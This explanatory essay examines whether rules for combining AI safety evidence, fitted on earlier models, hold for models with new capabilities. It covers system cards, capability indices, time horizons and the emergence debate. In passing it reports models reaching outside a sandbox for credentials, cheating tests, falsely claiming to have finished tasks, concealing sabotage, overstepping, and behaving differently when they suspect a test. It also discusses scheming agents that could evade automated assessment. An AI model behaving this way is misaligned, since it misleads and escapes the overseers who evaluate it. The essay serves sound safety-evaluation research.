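# Whether rules for combining AI safety evidence, fitted on earlier models, hold for models with new capabilities

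## What an automated safety assessment is and what it learns from earlier models

A safety assessment of an AI model judges how likely the model is to cause serious harm. Developers make one before they release a model and often revise it afterwards. The assessment combines many pieces of evidence of uneven quality, such as benchmark scores, reports from people who deliberately attacked the model and records of incidents, into a verdict. In an automated safety assessment, software does some or all of that work. The software needs a weight for each piece of evidence, and the weights have to come from earlier models because nobody has yet seen how the new one behaves in use.

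### A release decision and its evidence

A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model and explains why it considers the model fit for release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, draws on evidence of these kinds:

- tests of whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, on which it differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1;
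- measures of its skill at AI research and of how far AI has sped up Anthropic's own work, with outside testers' findings alongside;
- hacking tests, on all of which it matched or beat Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5;
- a search for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), which turned up none of critical severity;
- long conversations on harmful subjects, where it did better than before on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations;
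- tests of the model as an agent, acting on a computer by itself, where it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

These results are mixed. Anthropic released the model with the biological safeguards it already used for two earlier models, and rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as "low". Combining the evidence means deciding how much the poor refusal rate should count against the clean jailbreak search, and whether either is relevant to misalignment, and no single test settles these questions.

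The *integrator* is whoever or whatever combines the evidence, and the result is an *overall safety assessment*, which may be a single probability, a long risk report or a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given context of operation. The paper splits a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments, where an argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. Aircraft engineers can take much of that rule from a precise specification and a list of known failure modes, but AI developers have no such specification, as Lee and colleagues point out, and discover what a model can do only after training it.

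So the rule has to come from experience with earlier models. In the Opus 5.5 card, for example, Anthropic judged that the model could not stand in for the rare experts needed to make a novel biological or chemical weapon, partly because it had not improved on several weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1.

### Forms an automated integrator can take

Two results about a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, show how software might combine safety evidence. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested the model in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Most tasks could not be solved inside it. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. It also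 said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, a tendency known as evaluation awareness. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

The simplest integrator is a formula that multiplies each result by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. Analysts choose the weights that would have given the right verdicts on earlier models. A fixed procedure of this sort is called an *aggregation rule*. Under this rule, the fall from 21% to 3.1% moves the score towards "safe" by a set amount, and the extra suspicion moves it back by another set amount, whether or not the two are related.

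A Bayesian network can represent this connection. It is a diagram of the quantities involved, with an arrow wherever one affects another and a table of probabilities for each quantity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 3.1% escape rate is nine times as probable from a safe model as from an unsafe one when the model doesn't suspect a test. This *likelihood ratio* of 9 determines how far the evidence should shift the assessor's belief. From even odds, the probability that the model is safe rises to 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. If the model does suspect a test, an unsafe one might also behave well, and the ratio could drop to 1.5. The same escape rate then raises the probability only to 1.5/(1.5 + 1), or 60%. The network can account for this difference only because someone included an arrow from the model's suspicion to the escape rate.

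A third possibility is an AI system that reads all the reports and writes a verdict in prose. It needs no predefined list of inputs, so it can pick up a behaviour that nobody had thought to list. But nobody can look up how much weight it gave the suspicion. It learned in training what a sound verdict is, from what people wrote and approved of when they were looking at older models.

### Calibration

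An integrator that assigns probabilities to claims is *calibrated* if those probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. Suppose it assigns 90% to each of 100 claims of the form "this model will not do X after release". It is calibrated at that level if about 90 of them hold, and overconfident if only 70 do.

Eighty of the 100 claims concern behaviour that testers know from earlier models, and 76 of those (95%) hold. The other 20 concern something new, and 14 of those (70%) hold. The total is still 90 out of 100, so the integrator's record looks perfect, but claims about new behaviour fail three times as often as it predicts.

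Estimates of small risks are also hard to check, because there are few models to check them against. Suppose an integrator estimates a 1% chance of disaster for each of twenty models, and no disaster occurs. If the models are independent and the true risk is 1%, the probability of this outcome is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If the true risk is 5%, five times the estimate, there is still about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing no disaster that would reveal the error. The record therefore favours the lower risk by only a little over two to one.

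### Agent N assesses agent N+1

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, 2026) describes how AI development might proceed through a sequence of agents, each more capable than the last. Copies of agent N work with human researchers to make agent N+1 safe. They then produce an overall safety assessment, which in this account is the probability, given the evidence, that agent N+1 is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys agent N+1, which then helps assess agent N+2.

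The assessment has to be calibrated and show low risk. A well-calibrated estimate of 60% would be informative but would not justify deployment. Because agent N+1 will also do research, the assessment must cover whether anyone will be able to check that research. The chain depends on agent 0 not scheming, and on the hope that each step up in capability is small enough for agent N to handle. A new ability in agent N+1 could make a step too large.

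In the early stage that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, agents run experiments, generate test environments and monitor outputs, while humans do most of the combining of evidence. They judge how far the results generalise and whether the evidence suffices, and may do so quite informally, for instance by surveying research staff. Later, the agents propose their own research directions and metrics and increasingly assemble the assessments themselves, using concepts that people may find unfamiliar. The human role shrinks to something like that of a funding body reading its grantees' reports.

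Bowkis and colleagues trace the problem to the kind of task that the agents take over. *Crisp* tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, while *fuzzy* tasks don't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if nobody can write down the rule. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement of the answer is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, without good evidence. Bowkis and colleagues place two parts of safety assessment in this hard-to-supervise group: judging what an indirect measure, such as an honesty test, shows about real-world behaviour, and combining pieces of evidence whose errors may be correlated. They suggest that Bayesian networks might help with the correlations. An agent that learns such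 tasks from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that humans don't catch.

Physicists abandoned the aether because they kept running experiments and the wrong theory did little damage in the meantime. Psychologists, whose hypotheses are harder to test, correct their errors less well. Safety researchers may not get the chance to correct an overoptimistic assessment, because it leads to deployment, and a misaligned model could do irreversible harm before anyone traces the error.

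This is an argument rather than an experiment, and its data support some parts better than others. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29%. These figures show that models produce bad work on hard tasks, but not that they make mistakes when combining good work. People who know that AI-written research contains hidden errors can also discount all of it. If they discount it by roughly the right amount, they would end up slow and cautious rather than overconfident.

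Experience also sometimes corrects a verdict without intolerable harm. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Anthropic thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Anthropic overrode those arguments because the incidents had made it less sure of them. It could do so because the incidents were survivable, whereas Bowkis and colleagues worry about errors whose first clear sign is a catastrophe.

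### Policy thresholds and behavioural thresholds

A model "crossing a threshold" can mean two things, and only one of them is a problem for a rule learned from earlier models.

A *policy threshold* is a capability level that triggers stronger safeguards under a developer's safety framework. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Its higher threshold, CB-2, covers models that could replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. Its threshold for AI research is a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. A *behavioural threshold* is the point at which a model starts to do something that earlier models did not do, or did only at chance level.

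A model can cross a policy threshold without doing anything new. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes Anthropic's view that it has not reached the research threshold, and cites an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that AI was speeding up research inside the company by about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3. A rise from 1.9 to 2 would be enough to cross the threshold. Developers have also tightened safeguards without seeing dangerous behaviour. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, note that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

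A model can also do something new without crossing a threshold in a policy. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, completed a calculation about very small black-hole universes that had been too laborious for physicists to finish in 2003. No weapons threshold depends on that ability, and it may seem new only because no earlier model had attempted the calculation. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had become better at concealing sabotage and more prone to overstep when operating a computer, and that neither change affected the decision to deploy. These were increases rather than first appearances, but they show that a safety-relevant change in behaviour need not cross a policy threshold either.

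A policy threshold is a point on the scale that an aggregation rule already uses, but a behavioural threshold may fall outside that scale.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Anthropic's documents show that AI supplies much of the evidence and some of the criticism in its safety assessments, but people still make the final judgment. Its May 2026 system card lists automated monitoring of internal model use and an automated behavioural audit among the main evidence on alignment. In July, Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date as measured by that audit, ahead of three predecessors.

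Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) went furthest towards automated assessment by including Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or over-redacted anything the company knew. The model took 24 minutes and began by disclosing its conflict of interest. It reviewed the assessment, but people still combined the evidence.

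The final risk judgements are made rather informally. thezvi calls them "a function of vibes". In his account, staff gather a lot of data and then decide whether the new model, usually a little more capable than the last, has crossed a line. He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. Outside reviewers have been harsher about the reasoning. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very low catastrophic risk through automated research. METR also reviewed the August report's treatment of misalignment, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes that work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

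This is the early stage that Bowkis and colleagues describe, with a first step towards the later one. It is one company's practice, and other companies may have automated more or less.

### The question, stated exactly

A rule learned from earlier models can be a claim in prose rather than software. The August risk report claims that experience with prior Anthropic models makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely in the current ones. The February edition already listed "experience with prior models" among its grounds. Such a claim is a *fitted regularity*, a relation between evidence and outcome estimated from earlier models, even though it has no coefficients. The August report also lists among its limitations that "relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale", in which case experience with earlier models would no longer support the claim.

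Comparing a model with its latest predecessor has the same weakness, though it shows more gradually. Graders of a biology exercise estimated that the work participants did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without AI, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, and thezvi agrees. But he complains that it is unclear what higher number would have crossed it, and he doubts that assessing one modest improvement after another would catch a change in kind before it happened.

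Assessors have test results and some record of later conduct for models 1 to N. They use these to fit a rule that gives calibrated verdicts on those models, then apply it to model N+1, which does something none of the others did. The tests may miss the new behaviour, in which case the rule gives the same verdict it would have given without it. If the tests detect the behaviour, the rule applies a weight fitted on models in which the same result had a different meaning.

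## How an aggregation rule is fitted and what extending it to a new model assumes

To fit an aggregation rule, an analyst chooses the evidence variables and an outcome for them to predict, estimates a weight for each variable from earlier models, and checks whether the resulting probabilities are calibrated. These are ordinary statistical steps, but in safety work the first difficulty is with the outcome.

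### Choosing an outcome to predict

The most important outcome to predict is a catastrophe, but no AI model has yet caused one of the kind that safety frameworks describe. A table of past models would have "no" in every row for that outcome, and a rule fitted to it would put every model's risk near zero, whatever the tests found. Analysts therefore have to predict a substitute outcome that varies between models, such as incidents after release, experts' risk ratings, or results on a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one.

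Each of these substitutes is affected by things other than danger. Incident counts rise with the number of users and fall with better safeguards, and they exist only for models that a developer chose to release. Expert ratings reflect what the experts believed about earlier models. A harmless task may require different skills from the dangerous task it stands in for.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a rule of this sort. Their outcome is harmful capability uplift, U, which is people's performance on a task with an AI model divided by their performance with ordinary tools such as web search. A value of 5 means that the model makes people five times as good at the task. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so participants do proxy tasks, for instance designing a protocol for a harmless protein. Such trials take months. To keep up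 with new releases, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest forecasting uplift from benchmark scores (BM) with a regression:

U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each β is a weight estimated from earlier models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each point on a biology exam adds 0.03 to the forecast uplift and each point on an instruction-following test adds 0.01. A new model that scores 70 on the exam and 80 on the test gets a forecast of 2.1 + 0.8 = 2.9. Under the proposal, developers would run human trials only as spot checks and on models whose forecast crosses a set threshold. If the threshold is 5 and the model's real uplift is 6, developers would skip the trial that would have exposed the error, unless they happened to pick the model for a spot check.

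There is also very little data to fit. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks, but only five report a ratio. Those five yield nine ratios between 0.94 and 2.5, from different tasks and study designs. For drafting plans to acquire bioweapons, the study in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a ratio of 2.1, while a later study of the same kind found 1.5 for the same model. When two measurements of one model differ this much, nine ratios are too few to determine the weights of several benchmarks.

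### Estimating the weights and checking them

Given a table of evidence and outcomes, a computer finds the weights that bring the rule's predictions closest to the outcomes. Any flexible rule will match the data used to fit it, so the analyst checks it on data held back from the fit. The choice of held-back data determines what this check can show.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted a statistical model to the answers that 192 language models gave on eight safety benchmarks. To test whether a few well-chosen questions could replace a full benchmark, they split the language models at random 20 times, each time fitting on 75% and testing on the other 25%. About ten questions, chosen one at a time to suit each model, were enough for several of the benchmarks. This is good evidence that the method works for other models from the same period.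 But a random split puts some of the newest models in the fitting set, while someone assessing a new release has only older models to fit on. Testing the method for that use requires splitting the models by release date, fitting on the earlier ones and predicting the results of the later ones.

### The capabilities index

*Item response theory* comes from educational testing, where it allows examiners to compare students who sat different exams. The research organisation Epoch AI uses it to combine benchmark scores into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which rests on one equation:

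P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the test, and the slope a determines how sharply results change around that difficulty. When C equals D, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Ho and colleagues apply the equation to whole benchmarks, where the left-hand side is the expected score.

C, D and a can't be observed directly, so the fit estimates them together by comparing models through the benchmarks they share. For example, suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 1. Model A scores 73% on the first, which puts its capability one unit above that benchmark's difficulty. Model M scores 50% on the first benchmark and 73% on the second, so the second is one unit easier. Model B scores 50% on the second. A is therefore two units more capable than B, although they were never tested on the same benchmark.

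Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared gap between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. The equation alone does not fix the scale, because adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

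Epoch AI now fits a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to these two. It gives the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model therefore needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

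Two choices about the input affect what the index measures. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, explains that Epoch AI rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero, and uses a model's best result on each benchmark across settings. The best result is sensible for estimating what a model can do, but it would be a poor guide to what the model usually does, such as how often it oversteps its instructions.

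The equation also assumes that one number captures a model's ability. Ho and colleagues say this is false but adopt it for simplicity. The index works fairly well for capability, accounting for about 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But the remaining errors have a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves locating images, where Google's Gemini models do better than predicted.

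A single number summarizes safety results much less well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variance between models on their eight benchmarks and three factors explained 77%. They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, and models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. If the eight scores were averaged, refusing more often would raise a model's score on some benchmarks and lower it on another.

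### How much a test result is worth

Items differ in how much they contribute to an estimate of ability. If a model's ability rises slightly, its chance of answering an item correctly rises by a·p(1 − p) per unit, where p is its current chance. The random variation in a single right-or-wrong answer has variance p(1 − p). Dividing the square of the first quantity by the second gives the item's information:

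I = a²p(1 − p)

At p = 0.5, this is 0.25a². At p = 0.99, it is 0.0099a², about 1/25 as much. An item that a model solves 1% of the time is just as uninformative as one it solves 99% of the time.

Tests measure a model's ability less precisely when the model solves nearly all the items. The standard error of an ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. With a slope of 1, a hundred items that a model solves half the time give a standard error of 0.2. If a new model solves 99% of them, the standard error is about 1.0, which is nearly the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the scale that Ho and colleagues use.

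Very hard tests cause the opposite problem. As Ho and colleagues note, few models score well on the newest benchmarks, so most of the data lie on the flat bottom of the curve and the fit probably overestimates those benchmarks' difficulty. Epoch AI reduces this problem by including a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 0.1 and 0.9. This requirement keeps badly measured models out of the index, but anyone assessing an excluded model has no index score for it.

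### METR's time horizon

The *time horizon* uses almost the same curve but takes difficulty from people instead of estimating it from AI results. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that ranged from a second's work to 30 hours'. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, which took them 2,529 hours in total. A task's length, t, is the geometric mean of the successful times, with a researcher's estimate where no usable time exists. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted

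P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here log h replaces ability and log t replaces difficulty. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β = 1. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

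In a second fit, Kwa and colleagues drew a straight line through the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date, and found that horizons had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The first fit did not use release dates, so the steady growth is a finding about the models and does not follow from the curve.

A developer could use a horizon in a safety assessment as a measure of how much a model might accomplish unsupervised, but the number is less exact than it looks. In January, one of the original paper's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. In March, METR (2026) showed how much estimates at the top end depend on the choice of curve. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, close to the limit of a task suite with no task longer than 30 hours. When METR changed every failure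 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success and refitted the curve, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the model's record was now strictly better. This happens because occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and with too few long tasks to constrain it, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Separately, leaving out the tasks with published solutions lowered the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

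A model's repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Models succeeded every time or failed every time on 83% of the tasks they tried, compared with the roughly 60% expected if repeated attempts were independent. Eight attempts at one task therefore carry much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks, and an aggregation rule that counts every attempt equally will overstate the certainty of its results.

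Safety questions also often concern success rates far from 50%. A developer might want to know which tasks a model will complete 99% of the time, or which safeguards it will defeat once in a thousand attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring a 99% horizon accurately would require many more tasks, and the result would depend much more on broken tasks and choices of method.

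### Why the error bars stay narrow

Assessors often want to know what the next model will score, and a line fitted to earlier models comes with a *prediction interval*, a range that should contain the new score with a stated probability. Suppose eight models sit at equally spaced release dates, numbered x = 1 to 8, and their scores scatter around a straight line. The typical error of a prediction at x is the size of that scatter multiplied by

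√(1 + 1/8 + (x − 4.5)²/42)

The 1 stands for the new model's own scatter around the line. The 1/8 reflects the slight uncertainty about the line's height that remains after fitting it to eight models. The last term reflects uncertainty about the line's slope and grows with distance from the average date, 4.5; the 42 is the sum of the eight squared distances from that average. The factor is 1.06 at the average date, 1.27 for the next model at x = 9 and 1.57 at x = 12, so the prediction error four steps beyond the data is only about 50% larger than in the middle of it.

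The interval widens so little because the formula assumes the line continues. Suppose scores rise by one point per step up to the eighth model and by two points per step after it, with a scatter of half a point. The table shows the 95% intervals an analyst would report and how far the prediction would fall short, leaving aside the new model's own scatter.

| Position of the model | Error factor | 95% interval | Shortfall if the slope doubles after x = 8 |
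|---|---|---|---|
| x = 4.5 | 1.06 | ±1.3 points | none |
| x = 9 | 1.27 | ±1.6 points | 1 point |
| x = 10 | 1.36 | ±1.7 points | 2 points |
| x = 12 | 1.57 | ±1.9 points | 4 points |

The first model after the change still falls inside its interval, but by x = 12 the error is about twice the stated margin.

Something like this has happened to both of the measures above. Ho and colleagues looked for a bend in their data, and the best fit put it in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before and 0.69 after. They also extended the line as it stood in September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's models, probably because of the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They had picked that date as the worst case for the forecast, so the small miss is fairly reassuring.

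The time horizon moved further from its trend. METR estimated in its January note that the horizon had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper. Doubling every 207 days would have produced about 2.5-fold growth, and doubling every 166 days, the fast end of the interval, only a little over threefold. Kwa and colleagues had warned that the trend might have sped up since 2024, but the interval around their long-run estimate could not account for that. Analysts can build conformal intervals from the sizes of past errors without assuming a straight-line trend, though these intervals still depend on the new model resembling the old ones.

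### Three ways a fitted rule fails on a new model

A fitted rule can fail because **the inputs leave the observed range**. METR warns that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It added the warning in May 2026, on the day it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on its chart. That model also scored well above the earlier trend on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index. A rule might, for example, convert a time horizon into the chance that a model could complete a long act of sabotage without help. If the rule was fitted on models with horizons between one minute and 12 hours, it would still return a probability for a model with a horizon of 40 hours. But no tasks are long enough to confirm that horizon, and there is no data from earlier models on what a horizon that long means for sabotage. The probability would come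 entirely from the shape of the curve the analyst chose.

A rule can also fail while every input stays in its usual range, because **the relation between inputs and outcome changes**. METR's method treats each tenfold increase in task length as the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relation between length and difficulty from the data and found that it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An analyst who had watched models move quickly through the flat stretch would have expected too much from the next few. The effect on METR's chart is limited, since Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of the models' underlying ability, once rescaled, almost match METR's original figures. They could find the flat stretch only because many models had already passed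 through it, and someone assessing the first model to enter a new stretch would not have that data.

The same failure would be harder to notice in the uplift regression. Suppose the earlier models only answered questions, and each extra point they scored on a biology exam went with a small gain for their users. A new model gets the same exam score but also plans the work, checks each step and corrects the user's mistakes. The regression would forecast the same uplift as for its predecessor, although the new model helps much more. Vaccaro and colleagues name several things that could raise uplift in this way, including access to tools, more computation per answer and users who have had time to practise. They recommend that trials measure these conditions, and they propose using the regression for new minor versions of a model. A minor version is less likely to change the relation between exam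 score and uplift, but version numbers are a marketing decision, so they don't guarantee that the relation still holds.

In the remaining case, **a variable that never varied before starts to matter**. Suppose testers record whether a model copies itself to another server, and no earlier model has done so. The column contains only zeros, so every weight for it fits the data equally well. If the analyst adds the usual small penalty on large weights, the fitted weight is exactly zero. When a new model does copy itself, the testers record a 1, but the rule multiplies it by zero, so the copying doesn't affect the verdict.

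Common ways of cleaning data can produce this failure before fitting starts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed every question on which all their models behaved alike, because such questions can't distinguish between those models. Removing these and the unanswered questions cut their set from 5,255 items to 5,067. This was correct for their purpose, but if all 192 models refused a certain request for help with a weapon, the test no longer includes that request, and the next model could comply with it unnoticed. Shortening the test makes this more likely. Three fixed tests of 25 questions each recover their three factors with under 2% of the suite, by concentrating on questions that separated past models. A developer could use the short tests for routine comparisons and still run the discarded questions on every new model, at some extra cost.

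The capabilities index has a related gap. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. An analyst who relied on the overall score could miss a model with exceptional hacking skills and average results elsewhere. To examine Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, Epoch AI built a separate index from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. It knew to examine that field because Anthropic had already claimed a large advance there.

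Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite uplift ratio as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. The ratio becomes infinite when people without AI cannot do a harmful task at all and people with it can, because its denominator is then zero. This flag is sensible, but a small trial can trigger it wrongly. If one unaided person in 200 could do the task, a group of 25 unaided people would still contain no successes about 88% of the time, so the trial could flag a task that some people can already do. The flag also compares people with and without AI, so it can be triggered by a model that is no more capable than its predecessor. A regression cannot use an infinite value, so someone has to exclude the flagged model from the formula and judge how dangerous it is.

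## Whether new abilities appear suddenly or predictably

How often a fitted rule is applied to abilities absent from its data depends on how abilities arise. An analyst can estimate a weight for an ability that grows gradually, because earlier models already have weak versions of it, but not for one that appears suddenly, because every earlier model scores zero on it. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how abilities arise. They mostly accept the same test scores, but disagree about whether a jump in a score reflects a jump in the model's ability and whether anyone could have predicted it.

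### The original claim

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller language models lack it and larger ones have it. They inferred that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. They measured size by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or by the computation used in training. By either measure, performance stays near chance until models reach some size, then rises well above chance.

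Published results include examples of abilities that appeared only in larger models. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Some techniques also helped only larger models. For example, prompting a model to write out its reasoning step by step beat ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion parameters.

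A flat trend can mislead even people who know the models well. GPT-3 could not beat chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a different design at a similar size. PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that change.

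Wei and colleagues also saw that scoring might partly explain the jumps. If a long answer earns a point only when every character is right, a model can improve for a long time before its score rises. On six tests with apparent jumps, they found that the probability assigned to the correct answer rose even in small models whose scores were still near chance. They thought this explanation incomplete, because jumps also occurred on tests where the model only had to choose between options.

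### The reply that sharp metrics create the jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that suspicion into a mathematical argument. Language models write in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word or part of one. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability

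P(whole answer correct) = p^L

For an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance of getting a token right | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

The loss is −log p, the quantity that developers reduce in training. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that it falls as a power of the number of parameters, N:

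loss = (N/c)^α, with α below zero

With an exponent of −1/3, chosen here for illustration, every tenfold increase in parameters roughly halves the loss. Moving from the second row of the table to the third, or from the third to the fourth, therefore takes about ten times as many parameters. The model improves steadily as it grows, but someone who looks only at the last column would think an ability had appeared suddenly.

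Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model in the top row gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. The tester would then conclude that the model cannot do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the argument on four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. When they scored addition and multiplication problems as correct only if the whole answer was right, the ability seemed to appear suddenly for answers of four or five digits. When they instead counted the incorrect tokens in the same outputs, performance improved smoothly with model size. With a larger test set, they found that even the smallest model got whole answers right more often than chance.

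Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the original examples. Two of its 39 preferred metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One requires an exact match, and the other, used for multiple-choice questions, gives a point only if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option. The 92% figure would be weaker evidence that the metrics caused the apparent jumps if most BIG-Bench tests used those two metrics anyway, although many tests report several. For the LaMDA models, whose outputs were public, the jumps disappeared when they replaced the multiple-choice metric with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

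Researchers have also produced jumps in measured ability on purpose. Small networks that improve steadily at classifying handwritten characters seem to gain the ability suddenly when they get credit only for classifying several characters correctly. This shows that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created every recorded jump.

The argument fits the arithmetic example well. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) cites scores of 1%, 8% and 80% for models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If each answer had four tokens, per-token accuracy would be 32%, 53% and 95%. The first increase in size is about twofold and the second more than thirteenfold, so a larger second gain is unsurprising. Much of the jump from 8% to 80% comes from scoring whole answers and from having no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

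Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". He and his colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they write that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that the earlier claims were probably a product of how researchers analysed the results. They limit their explanation to a particular task and a particular family of models.

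### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Later work found cases that the choice of metric does not explain. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same English and Chinese text and plotted test results against each model's average loss on its training text. Models of different sizes with the same loss had nearly the same scores, so loss predicted scores better than size did.

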